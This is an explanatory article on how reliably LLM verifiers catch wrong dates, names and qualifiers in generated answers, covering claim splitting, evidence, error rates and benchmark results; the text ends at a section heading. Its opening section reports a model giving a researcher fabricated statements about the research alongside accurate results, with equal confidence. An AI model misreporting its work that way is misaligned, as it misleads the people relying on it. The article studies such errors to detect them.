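# How reliably LLM verifiers detect fine-grained factual errors in generated answers

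## What a verifier does and what counts as a fine-grained error

An LLM verifier is a large language model (LLM) that judges whether an answer written by a language model, called the generator, is factually wrong in whole or in part. The generator and verifier can be different models or the same model given different instructions. Companies and researchers use verifiers to screen answers before anyone relies on them and to measure how often a generator makes errors. The difficult case is a broadly correct answer that contains a wrong date, name, number or qualifier.

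Current generators still make such mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports slightly fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship in July 2026, than for GPT-5.5. The comparison used conversations that users had flagged for errors, so it was a harder test than ordinary use. In 2025, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong on ordinary ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o.

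An answer's tone does little to help a reader find false claims. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a researcher accurate tables of results and three fabricated statements about the research, all with the same confidence. The researcher caught the fabrications by challenging inconsistencies in the model's account. But careful human checking is slow. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had students mark the errors in 600 model answers, which took about ten minutes per answer. Verifiers make mistakes too, but the main reason to use one is that it can read everything a generator writes.

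### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose someone asks a generator who Marie Curie was, and the answer is this:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She moved to Paris to continue her studies, and there she met Pierre Curie. She discovered radioactivity, and with Pierre she discovered polonium and radium. The two of them shared in the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. She received a second Nobel Prize, in chemistry, in 1910, and she is the only person to have won two. During the First World War she organised mobile X-ray teams.

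The answer reads well and most of it is true. It contains twelve claims, where a claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself.

| No. | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Correct |
| 2 | She was born in 1867. | Correct |
| 3 | She moved to Paris to continue her studies. | Correct |
| 4 | She met Pierre Curie in Paris. | Correct |
| 5 | She discovered radioactivity. | Wrong: Henri Becquerel did |
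| 6 | She discovered polonium with Pierre. | Correct |
| 7 | She discovered radium with Pierre. | Correct |
| 8 | She and Pierre shared in the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | Correct |
| 9 | Her second Nobel Prize was in chemistry. | Correct |
| 10 | She received her second Nobel Prize in 1910. | Wrong: it was 1911 |
| 11 | She is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes. | Wrong: she was the first |
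| 12 | She organised mobile X-ray teams in the First World War. | Correct |

NobelPrize.org's page on the physics prize, *Marie Curie*, dates Becquerel's discovery to 1896 and says it inspired the Curies' work. The page on the chemistry prize, also titled *Marie Curie*, dates that prize to 1911. It also says that Curie produced radium as a pure metal in 1910. Since the prize citation mentions the isolation of radium, 1910 is a tempting mistake for the prize year.

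A full verification procedure has five stages, which claim 10 can illustrate. The first stage splits the answer into statements. A single score for a long answer can be high because the answer stays on topic, and *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) warns that such a score can conceal local errors. Its splitting prompt therefore tells the model to keep dates, places, names, numbers and causal statements intact. If the splitter reduced claim 10 to "she received a second Nobel Prize", the error would be lost before the claim was judged. Methods also differ in what they extract. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), the 2023 scoring method FActScore extracts statements that each hold one piece of information, while VeriScore, from 2024, keeps only those that can be verified.

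In the second stage, the verifier may receive a document as evidence, search for one, or work closed-book, judging from its own knowledge without a supplied source. For claim 10, a search would ideally find the chemistry prize page. In the third stage, the verifier compares the claim with the evidence and picks a label. The judge in *Trust Before Fusion* chooses among supported (1 point), partially supported (0.5), unsupported (0) and uncertain (0).

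In the fourth stage, the verifier reports its result for the whole answer, for each claim, or for a span, meaning the exact words that contain the error (here "1910"). Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test such detectors, that flagged spans can be combined into a verdict on the whole answer, but that verdict does not show which words are wrong. In the last stage, the system revises the flagged text. Generating, verifying and revising in this way is called a correction loop. Many verifiers skip or merge stages. For example, Mishra and colleagues' system, FAVA, retrieves documents, then marks errors and writes the replacements in a single pass.

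### Types of fine-grained error

A fine-grained factual error is a wrong detail, such as a date, name, number, relation or qualifier, in an otherwise correct answer. A practical test is whether a small edit makes the sentence true. Changing one word fixes each of the three errors in the Curie answer: "1910" becomes "1911", "only" becomes "first", and "discovered radioactivity" becomes "investigated radioactivity". *PFME* (2024), a system for detecting and editing errors, calls such errors modifiable. By contrast, Mishra and colleagues would delete their example "Messi was never captain for Argentina football team" because the whole sentence is false.

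Most of the errors a verifier has to catch fall into six types. Three of the examples below come from the Curie answer, the one about the Eiffel Tower from the annotator instructions in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), and the two about the footballer Lionel Messi from Mishra and colleagues.

| Type | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. | The city is Paris. |
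| Wrong number or date | Curie received her second Nobel Prize in 1910. | The year was 1911. |
| Wrong relation | Lionel Messi acquired PSG. | The football club PSG acquired Messi. |
| Overgeneralisation | Curie is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes. | She was the first; four others have followed. |
| Unsupported detail | When free, Messi enjoys singing songs for his family. | No available evidence confirms or refutes it. |
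| Misattribution | Curie discovered radioactivity. | The discovery was Becquerel's. |

Published taxonomies classify the same errors differently. Mishra and colleagues use six categories: entity, relation, contradictory (the whole sentence is false), invented, subjective and unverifiable. They count a wrong date as an entity error. *FRED* (2025), which covers financial text, has separate categories for dates and numbers, and combines invented, subjective and unverifiable into one on the grounds that the boundaries between them are too subjective. *HAD* (2025) has a category for misinterpreted facts that includes confusion between people, periods or events, and claim 5 would fit there. Under Mishra and colleagues' scheme, claim 5 could be a relation error if the annotator corrects the verb, or an entity error if the annotator replaces Curie with Becquerel.

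A verifier's score on "entity errors" may cover different mistakes in different studies. People also find error types hard to apply. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, trained annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% of the time on the exact type of error.

One answer can also contain several types of error. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with marked errors, therefore labels individual spans of text. If a response combined, say, a wrong name with a fabricated source, a single label for the whole response would lose one of them.

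Unsupported details should be counted separately from false ones, because nobody has shown them to be false. Mishra and colleagues counted both unsupported details and statements of opinion as errors, and found at least one error in 59.8% of ChatGPT's answers and 70.2% of those from the smaller of two Llama 2 models. Counting only demonstrably false statements would have given lower figures. The encyclopedia project *LLMPEDIA* (2026) separated unsupported claims from false ones in an audit of 20,092 claims that models had written about 2,010 subjects. As the subjects became more remote from the encyclopedia's starting point, the share of claims judged true fell from 94.0% to 56.0%. The share judged false stayed under 2%, and nearly all of the change was in claims that the available evidence could not settle. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure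 subjects, but the audit does not establish this, because some of the unsettled claims may well be false and a verifier with the same evidence could not tell which.

### Factual correctness and faithfulness

A claim is factually correct if it agrees with the world, and faithful if a given source supports it, whether or not the source is right. A verifier that compares claims with a document measures faithfulness. Its verdict indicates factual correctness only to the extent that the document is accurate, complete and up to date.

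Claim 5 shows that a claim can be faithful to a source and still be false. Today I Found Out's *Four People Have Won the Nobel Prize Twice* (2011), a short trivia article, gives the discovery of radioactivity as the reason for Curie's physics prize, so a verifier with that article as its only source would have good grounds to pass the claim. The article would lead the verifier to flag the other two errors correctly, since it dates the chemistry prize to 1911 and names three more double winners. But it does not mention the X-ray teams, so a strict faithfulness check would also flag claim 12, even though that claim is true.

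Sources also go out of date. *Nobel Prize records*, an article by the German broadcaster DW, gives the number of scientists with two Nobel Prizes as four. That was right until 2022, when the chemist Barry Sharpless won his second. Claim 11 was also once true, from 1911 until 1962, when Linus Pauling received his second prize. Belikova and Rykov account for such changes in their definition by attaching a date to the world knowledge against which a checker tests a claim. They write that a claim may be supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to any body of evidence.

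*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gives models a written brief about a place, splits their answers into claims, and sorts each claim by whether it came from the brief and whether it is right. The four resulting groups distinguish models that misread the brief from models that add false material. Claims are graded against the brief even where it is wrong, so a model that silently corrected a mistake in it would lose credit. That rule suits a test of how well models use a source, but it would be a poor rule for a verifier meant to keep false statements from readers.

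### Four rates from one table

Suppose a verifier flags four of the twelve claims. It catches the wrong date (claim 10) and the wrong "only" (claim 11), but passes claim 5. The other two flags are false alarms. It flags claim 7 because it confuses the discovery of radium with the later isolation of the metal, and claim 8 because Becquerel shared the same prize. The counts fit in a two-by-two table.

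| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Verifier passes it | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Four rates follow from it.

- Recall is the share of real errors that the verifier flags: 2 of 3, or 67%. The remaining error is a miss, and the miss rate is one minus recall, here 33%.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that are really wrong: 2 of 4, or 50%.
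- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that the verifier flags: 2 of 9, or 22%.
- Error prevalence is the share of all claims that are wrong before any checking: 3 of 12, or 25%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the figure people tend to ask for first, and it is a poor guide here. Take a second verifier that passes everything. It is right about the nine correct claims and wrong about the three errors, so its accuracy is 9 of 12, or 75%. Its recall is zero. Its precision has no value at all, since it flagged nothing. The first verifier, which found two of the three errors, also gave nine right verdicts (two flags and seven passes) and so has exactly the same accuracy. The relation between the rates explains the tie:

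accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

When errors are rare, a verifier's accuracy depends mostly on how often it passes correct content. At the 4.5% error rate that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking, a verifier that passed everything would be 95.5% accurate.

Real models have come close to this. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) gave models news articles paired with summary sentences, some correct and some with an error planted as a test. Dolly, an early open model, passed 93.6% of the correct sentences. It flagged 3.2% of the sentences with a wrong date and at most 11.2% of those with any other type of error. If a quarter of the sentences were wrong, as in the Curie answer, those rates would give an accuracy of about 72%. Laban and colleagues instead reported balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share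 of correct items passed. A verifier that passes everything scores 50% on that measure, and Dolly scored just under 51%.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the first verifier, with its recall of 67% and false-alarm rate of 22%, checks 1,000 claims of which 45 are wrong, it flags 30 of the errors and about 212 of the 955 correct claims. Its precision drops from 50% to about 12%, although the verifier has not changed. OpenAI had a related difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, where it discounted a forecast rise in fabricated facts partly because the overall rate was very low and partly because the model judging that category was known to have lower precision.

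All of these figures depend on the unit of counting. The prevalence of errors in the Curie answer is 25% when counted by claim. It is 33% by sentence, because the three errors fall in two of the six sentences. It is 100% by whole answer, and a verifier that flagged the answer only for its wrong date would get full credit for recall despite missing the other two errors.

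## Choosing what the verifier sees: claims, context and evidence

Before a verifier judges a claim, its builder has to decide how to extract the claim from the answer, what evidence to provide with it, and whether to show the rest of the answer. Each of these choices can cause the verifier to miss an error.

### Cutting claims out of an answer

Splitting answers into single facts became common practice after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used it in *FActScore* to score biographies written by language models. They had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each sentence of a biography into facts. An answer's FActScore is the share of its facts that a chosen source, here Wikipedia, supports. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

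SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. As *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, SAFE also splits answers into single facts but checks them against Google results instead of a fixed source. It adds a step that rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name.

Both tools give a generator an overall score, and one lost fact hardly moves an average. It matters much more to a verifier that is supposed to catch one wrong word. Take the sentence in the Curie answer that ends "and she is the only person to have won two". A splitter could turn that ending into any of these claims:

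| Claim the splitter returns | True? | What happened to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | Yes | The splitter dropped "only". |
| Marie Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes. | Yes | The splitter corrected the mistake while copying it. |
| Marie Curie is the only person to have won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry. | Yes | Context from the rest of the answer made a false claim true. |
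| She is the only person to have won two. | Unclear | The claim does not say who "she" is, or two of what. |
| Marie Curie is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes. | No | The error survives. |

A perfect verifier would pass the first three claims, and the reader would still get the wrong sentence.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner et al., 2024) compared several methods for splitting text into claims on the same model-written biographies. The average number of usable claims per biography ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, depending on the method. On two sentences that were also split by hand, every method missed some claims. The paper recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support, but this does not recover missed claims.

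Estimates of how much detail is lost when answers are split into claims vary widely. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) tested four splitting methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot, all using GPT-4o. The methods included Claimify, the paper's own, and DnD, which splits a sentence and adds context in a single prompt. A language model listed the checkable details in each sentence, then looked for each one in the extracted claims.

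| Method | Checkable details that survive | Claims that follow from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 96.6% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 99.2% |

DnD kept the most details, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the answer. VeriScore lost many details, partly because it extracted nothing from about a third of the sentences in which human annotators found a factual claim.

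Splitting an answer into claims can make details too vague for the verifier to catch errors in them. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence gives the American flag 50 stars and 13 stripes, and a poor splitter returns the claim that the flag has "numerous stars and stripes". If the answer had said 48 stars, that claim would still be true.

Manual checks in other papers have found smaller losses. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked the claims extracted from 15 answers and found 3 missing, compared with 410 extracted. *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks veterinary answers, had problems in 11 of 120 text segments. Five were slight changes of meaning, and none was an omission. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT produced fewer claims than human annotators for 18 of 277 sentences. Part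 of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted, since a claim extracted without its number has lost a detail but wouldn't count as missing.

These figures cover true and false details together. False ones may well fare worse, because a language model that knows the right date could write it in place of the wrong one. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) guards against this by telling the splitter to copy claims word for word, but the copied claims then keep their pronouns.

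Without context, a claim can appear to be supported by evidence about a different person or thing. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A small verification model rejected only 22.4% of the unsupported claims when given the claims alone, and 38.8% when the claims included a detail that identified the person. Gunjal and Durrett chose the names to be confusing, so a verifier should do better than either figure on ordinary answers.

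Adding too much context to a claim can also make a verifier flag correct facts. Suppose the claim "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The compilation album was released in 2018". A source that confirms the year but does not call the album a compilation no longer supports the claim, so the verifier flags a correct date. Gunjal and Durrett estimated that two common rewriting methods caused this kind of problem in 1.7% and 9.6% of claims.

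Metropolitansky and Larson measured how missing context affects verdicts. They checked each claim against Google results as the splitter had written it, then restored all the missing context, searched again and rechecked it. Depending on the method, 6.5% to 7.4% of claims were supported as first written but not with the context restored, so a verifier that saw only the first version would have passed them.

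Given these losses, splitting claims may not be worthwhile. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. *MiniCheck* (2024) reported almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy when it judged small parts instead of whole claims, at two to four times the cost.

*AtomCite* (2026), which checks claims against cited pages in long documents, reports results with and without splitting claims into parts. Splitting raised the share of errors caught from 96.8–97.4% to 98.1–98.7%, but it lowered the share of correct multi-part claims that passed from 89–92% to 52–62%. The system passes a split claim only if every part passes, so each part is another chance for a false alarm. If the verifier wrongly flags 10% of correct parts, independently of one another, it will flag 34% of correct claims with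 four parts (1 − 0.9⁴).

Verifying claims without splitting them can also cause errors. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring mistake was passing a multi-part claim because the evidence supported some of its parts. A verifier that judged "She received a second Nobel Prize, in chemistry, in 1910" as a whole could make the same mistake, since most of the sentence is right. As a compromise, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes checking the parts and then scoring the evidence again against the full claim.

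With a strong verifier, a reasonable default is to judge short sentences whole and split sentences into separate claims only when they contain several facts. A simple program can then check that every number, every name and every qualifier such as "only" or "first" in the answer appears in at least one claim.

### Choosing the evidence

A closed-book verifier is the simplest to build because it needs no search, but it did badly in Min and colleagues' tests. They measured how well ChatGPT found unsupported facts, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. On biographies that ChatGPT had written, the closed-book score was 25.4 out of 100, while flagging every fact as unsupported would have scored 58.3. When ChatGPT received passages from the person's Wikipedia page, its score rose to 80.2.

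Closed-book verifiers, which work without retrieved passages, can lack the facts they need. In one example from Min and colleagues, they accepted the false statement that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. One verifier that had retrieved passages also accepted the statement.

Min and colleagues also examined 30 wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave when it had retrieved passages. In 70% of them, the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact. Other passages distracted the model in 17%, and 7% involved facts that depended on missing context. The model misjudged a fact despite having the right passage and no such complication in only one case (3%), and the dataset label was wrong in the remaining 3%. In this small sample, improving retrieval would have helped far more than improving the verifier.

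FActScore's automatic estimate came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but both scores are averages, in which misses and false alarms cancel out. Close agreement can therefore hide errors on individual facts. For ChatGPT's biographies, the best estimator gave a score of 58.7% and humans gave 58.3%, yet the estimator's F1 score for finding individual unsupported facts was only 70.5.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of evidence types on recent models. Its benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, starts from 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Eleven language models gave 170 answers, which an automatic splitter split into 1,913 usable claims. Three annotators judged each claim against up to ten web pages from a list of vetted domains. They found that the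 pages supported 929 claims, refuted 250 and could not settle 559. The other 175, such as opinions, could not be checked, which left 1,738 for testing.

Six models then labelled the claims Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. Four were open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the others were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Each model worked under twelve input settings, which combined four kinds of evidence with three amounts of context:

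- The evidence was nothing at all, the passage that the annotators had quoted, a long extract from the page around that passage, or short extracts from up to ten pages.
- The context was the claim alone, the claim with the date for which the label holds, or the claim with the date, the question and the full answer.

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Random guessing would get 0.313.

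| Evidence | Context | Llama-3.1-Swallow | Qwen3-Swallow | LLM-jp-4 | Mistral-Nemo-Ja | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claim | 0.444 | 0.463 | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| None | + date | 0.418 | 0.437 | 0.474 | 0.489 | 0.557 | 0.593 |
| None | + question and answer | 0.265 | 0.327 | 0.307 | 0.256 | 0.544 | 0.586 |
| Passage | Claim | 0.691 | 0.695 | 0.752 | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
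| Passage | + date | 0.684 | 0.666 | 0.741 | 0.745 | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Passage | + question and answer | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.370 | 0.334 | 0.714 | 0.750 |
| One page | Claim | 0.569 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.629 | 0.701 | 0.718 |
| One page | + date | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.716 | 0.726 |
| One page | + question and answer | 0.344 | 0.392 | 0.422 | 0.340 | 0.707 | 0.714 |
| Several pages | Claim | 0.458 | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.581 | 0.700 | 0.705 |
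| Several pages | + date | 0.521 | 0.622 | 0.618 | 0.584 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| Several pages | + question and answer | 0.353 | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.324 | 0.690 | 0.691 |

When the models saw only the claim, they did best with the quoted passage, scoring between 0.691 and 0.770. Replacing the passage with a page lowered each model's score by 0.025 to 0.122. Moving from one page to several lowered the open models' scores by another 0.046 to 0.111, but GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost almost nothing. With several pages, the gap between the best and worst model was three times as large as with the quoted passage. A builder who compared the six models only on quoted passages would have seen little reason to pay for the stronger ones.

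Even the setting with several pages is easier than a real search, because Niwa and colleagues made sure the extracts always included the passage behind the correct label, which a search engine can't guarantee. SAFE searches repeatedly. According to Metropolitansky and Larson, a model writes a query, reads the results and refines the query, five times in all, keeping the top three results each time.

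Stating the date made less difference, even though 46% of the benchmark's questions have answers that can change over time. It changed scores by at most 0.063 and had no significant effect on GPT-5.1, Sonnet 5 or LLM-jp-4. Still, it adds only one line to a prompt.

A search can also find nothing useful, and the builder has to decide what the verifier should do then. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks language models' reasoning steps. To catch as many errors as possible, it flags any step for which sources are absent or conflict, and leaves a person to sort out the false alarms. That policy would produce many flags on JSFactCheckBench, where the pages could not settle 559 of the 1,738 tested claims. Some of those claims are presumably true. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia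 did not support, they found support for three.

### Showing the rest of the answer

The surrounding answer can clarify what a claim means, but it can also make the claim look more credible. In JSFactCheckBench, adding the question and the full answer sharply lowered the scores of all four open models, regardless of what evidence they were given. LLM-jp-4 did worse because it accepted too many claims. With the quoted passage supplied, it labelled 54% of claims Supported, close to the true share of 53%. When it also saw the question and answer, it labelled 93% Supported.

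That leaves about 122 claims with any other label. Even if all of them were refuted claims, LLM-jp-4 would have missed about half of the benchmark's 250 refuted claims. The models' prompt included instructions to judge only the target claim and not to treat agreement with the answer as evidence.

GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 handled the extra text much better. Sonnet 5's macro-F1 fell by no more than 0.016 with any kind of evidence. GPT-5.1 lost similar amounts with three of the four kinds, but it fell from 0.776 to 0.714 with the quoted passage, the evidence that otherwise worked best for it. Extra text can therefore still hurt a strong model's performance. Because macro-F1 averages over three labels, these figures do not show how many refuted claims either model missed.

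A verifier can be shown only part of the answer. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gave the verifier a small claim to judge and a longer text that explained it. When the longer text was only the claim's original sentence, the share of claims that the verifier considered supported rose from 33.0% to 41.5%. Some of that increase must be an improvement, because nobody can verify "He was a director" without knowing who "he" was. But the biographies had no human labels, so some of the newly accepted claims may be false.

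On this evidence, the safest approach is to write the necessary context into the claim and withhold the rest of the answer. Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so the verifier can tell which words were not in the answer. A builder who wants to show the full answer can test its effect by running the same claims with and without it and comparing the share that the verifier passes. If that share is much higher with the answer shown, as it was with LLM-jp-4, the answer is influencing the verdicts.

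Niwa and colleagues also separated claims that directly answer the question from supplementary ones. If the question is whether an ambulance is free in Japan, "Calling an ambulance is generally free of charge" is a main claim, and a remark about hospital fees is supplementary. When given one page as evidence and no surrounding answer, all six models were less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, by 0.036 to 0.124, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them.

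| Model | All claims | Main claims | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.648 | 0.563 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.741 | 0.697 | 0.754 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.699 | 0.648 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.741 | 0.707 | 0.747 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.746 | 0.670 | 0.770 |

The mix of correct and incorrect claims was nearly the same in both groups, so it does not explain the gap. Supplementary claims were about two and a half times as common as main claims, so they dominated overall accuracy. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy but was worse on main claims than the three models closest to it, so the other three would have been better choices for a product whose users mostly want the direct answer.

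### Multiplying the stages

An error has to get through every step before the verifier can catch it. End-to-end recall is therefore roughly a product:

recall = extraction × evidence × judgement

Extraction is the share of errors that remain in at least one claim after the answer is split. Evidence is the share of those errors for which the verifier receives text that reveals the error. Judgement is the share of errors that the verifier flags when it has such text. Multiplied together, rates of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.85 mean that out of 100 errors, 95 remain after splitting, about 81 of those reach the verifier with adequate evidence, and the verifier flags about 69. Nearly a third of the errors go undetected, even though each stage has a rate of at least 0.85.

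The product also shows that even a perfect judge would give a recall of only 0.81 in this example, because the other errors never reach the judge in a form it can recognise.

The formula leaves out errors that a verifier sometimes flags without adequate evidence, either from its own knowledge or because it flags everything it cannot confirm. If it flagged 30% of the errors it received without adequate evidence, recall would rise from 0.69 to 0.73. If it flagged all of them, recall would reach 0.83, but with many more false alarms.

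Multiplying the stages' rates gives the exact overall rate only if each rate is measured on the errors that the previous stage passed on, in the form it passed them on. Builders often measure each stage separately instead, which can make the product too high or too low.

The product is too high if the judge was tested on easier evidence than it gets in use. Suppose the judge's rate of 0.85 was measured on quoted passages, and its rate on search results is 0.75. The true product is then 0.61. Splitting a sentence into claims badly can also spoil the search that follows. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "Miller has been described as an architect", cut from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search for the short claim could find a building architect with the same surname, and the verifier would then pass the claim on evidence about the wrong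 man.

Multiplying the average rates for each stage underestimates recall if the same errors are difficult at every stage. For example, if half the errors concern well-known facts, with evidence and judgement rates of 1.0, and half concern obscure ones, with rates of 0.7, both rates average 0.85. With extraction at 0.95 throughout, the product of the averages is 0.69, but recall is 0.71 because the search had already lost many of the errors that the judge would have missed.

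How well splitting text into smaller claims works can depend on the evidence and the verifier. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results only when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. Giving them all the same evidence could make results worse than not splitting. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the best claim size depends on the verifier and is not always the smallest. A builder who replaces the verifier should therefore retest the splitter.

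To find the weak stage reliably, a builder can send known errors through the whole system and record where each one disappears. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* similarly sorted its own wrong verdicts by cause: the splitting into claims, the evidence, an ambiguous label or the verifier's reasoning. For each missed error, the builder can read the extracted claims first and then the retrieved text. If a claim contains the error intact and the text contradicts it, the verifier is at fault.

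## Why verifiers pass wrong details, and what catches more of them

Verifiers pass some wrong details even when the claim they are checking states those details fully and clearly. Research points to five main reasons. Controlled tests support part of each explanation, and the rest is inference.

| Reason for the miss | What controlled tests show | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier does not know the fact. | The same verifier does far better when it gets the right passage. | Generator and verifier have the same gaps because they learned from similar text. |
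| The generator makes the same error every time. | Detectors do worse on repeated errors than on errors that vary. | Why a model repeats an error |
| A stronger generator wrote the answer. | The same verifier rejects fewer wrong answers from stronger generators on the same problems. | Stronger generators' errors pass because they come with fewer obvious mistakes. |
| The prompt is too general. | A list of error types raises detection in reasoning about images. | The gain carries over to wrong dates and names. |
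| The verifier favours its own text. | Models correct an error less often in their own reply than in a user's message. | This preference makes verifiers miss factual errors. |

### The verifier does not know the fact

A closed-book verifier can compare a claim only with what it learned in training. Often nothing else reveals the error, since "born in 1867" and "born in 1868" read equally well.

*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of false sentences that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, accepted. One gave the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, as 11777, when it is 11779. Another listed the actress Jennifer Coolidge in the cast of the film *Grown Ups* instead of Maria Bello. The third called Ella Fitzgerald's mother "Height Fitzgerald".

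Three selected examples cannot establish a miss rate or prove that the verifiers missed errors because they lacked knowledge. Tests that change only what the verifier can read provide better evidence. In two such tests, by Min and colleagues and by Niwa and colleagues, the same models did far better when given relevant passages.

A builder can check for this cause by asking the verifier the question that a missed claim answers, without showing it the claim. If the verifier cannot give Ronkonkoma's ZIP code, better instructions are unlikely to help it catch a wrong one. The verifier needs a source, which requires a search for each claim and leads to false alarms when the search finds nothing.

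Fan and colleagues' system, CorVer, uses a cheaper check. It scores a sentence in three steps:

1. A small model extracts triplets from the sentence, each with a subject, a relation and an object. CorVer keeps the subject and object of the first usable triplet and discards the relation.
2. An index counts how often the words of the subject and object occur near each other in a fixed copy of Wikipedia.
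3. The sentence scores −0.2 if the count is zero, −0.1 if it is 1 to 4, 0 if it is 5 to 19, and +0.1 if it is 20 or more.

The false pairs in all three examples had a count of zero, so CorVer penalised every sentence that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. The lookup is also fast. Fan and colleagues cite about 20 milliseconds per query for the same kind of index on a much larger collection of text.

CorVer produces rewards for training a generator, and nobody has tested it as a verifier of finished answers. But Fan and colleagues checked by hand 700 sentences from answers by the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Only 24% of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. A verifier that flagged every zero-count sentence in that sample would have had a precision of 76%. Precision would be lower with a generator that makes fewer errors, because a larger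 share of the zero-count sentences would be correct statements of rare facts. The sample cannot be used to estimate recall, because it has fixed numbers of sentences from each range of counts.

A count of co-occurrences also leaves several kinds of error untouched:

- It cannot judge the relation. "Messi acquired PSG" and "PSG acquired Messi" get the same count.
- It ignores details outside the chosen pair. One answer said that the Philadelphia Flyers beat the Buffalo Sabres in the Stanley Cup final with a win in game 5 on May 19, 1975. The deciding game was game 6, on May 27. CorVer looked up only the team and the Sabres, found a count of 16,484 and rewarded the sentence.
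- It cannot tell a popular mistake from a popular fact, because both put the same names together often.

Fan and colleagues tried to close two of these gaps. One variant added the relation's words to the search when a pair was common, and another checked every pair in the sentence and used the lowest count. Both made training less effective. With either variant, the trained model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was about 61%, compared with 66% under the original rule. Fan and colleagues suspect that checking every pair penalised true sentences because Wikipedia covers secondary details too thinly. A verifier should respond to a count of zero by searching for evidence rather than declaring the claim false.

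A verifier's lack of knowledge can also lead it to reject correct answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that verifiers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the generator's. When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of its explanations contained a mistake in its own solution.

The same habit makes the verifier miss an error when both models arrive at the same wrong answer. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct answer and pass about half of the wrong ones, because they match its own. A date or a name has many more possible wrong values, so the two models should rarely give the same wrong one unless something leads them both to it.

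### The generator makes the same error every time

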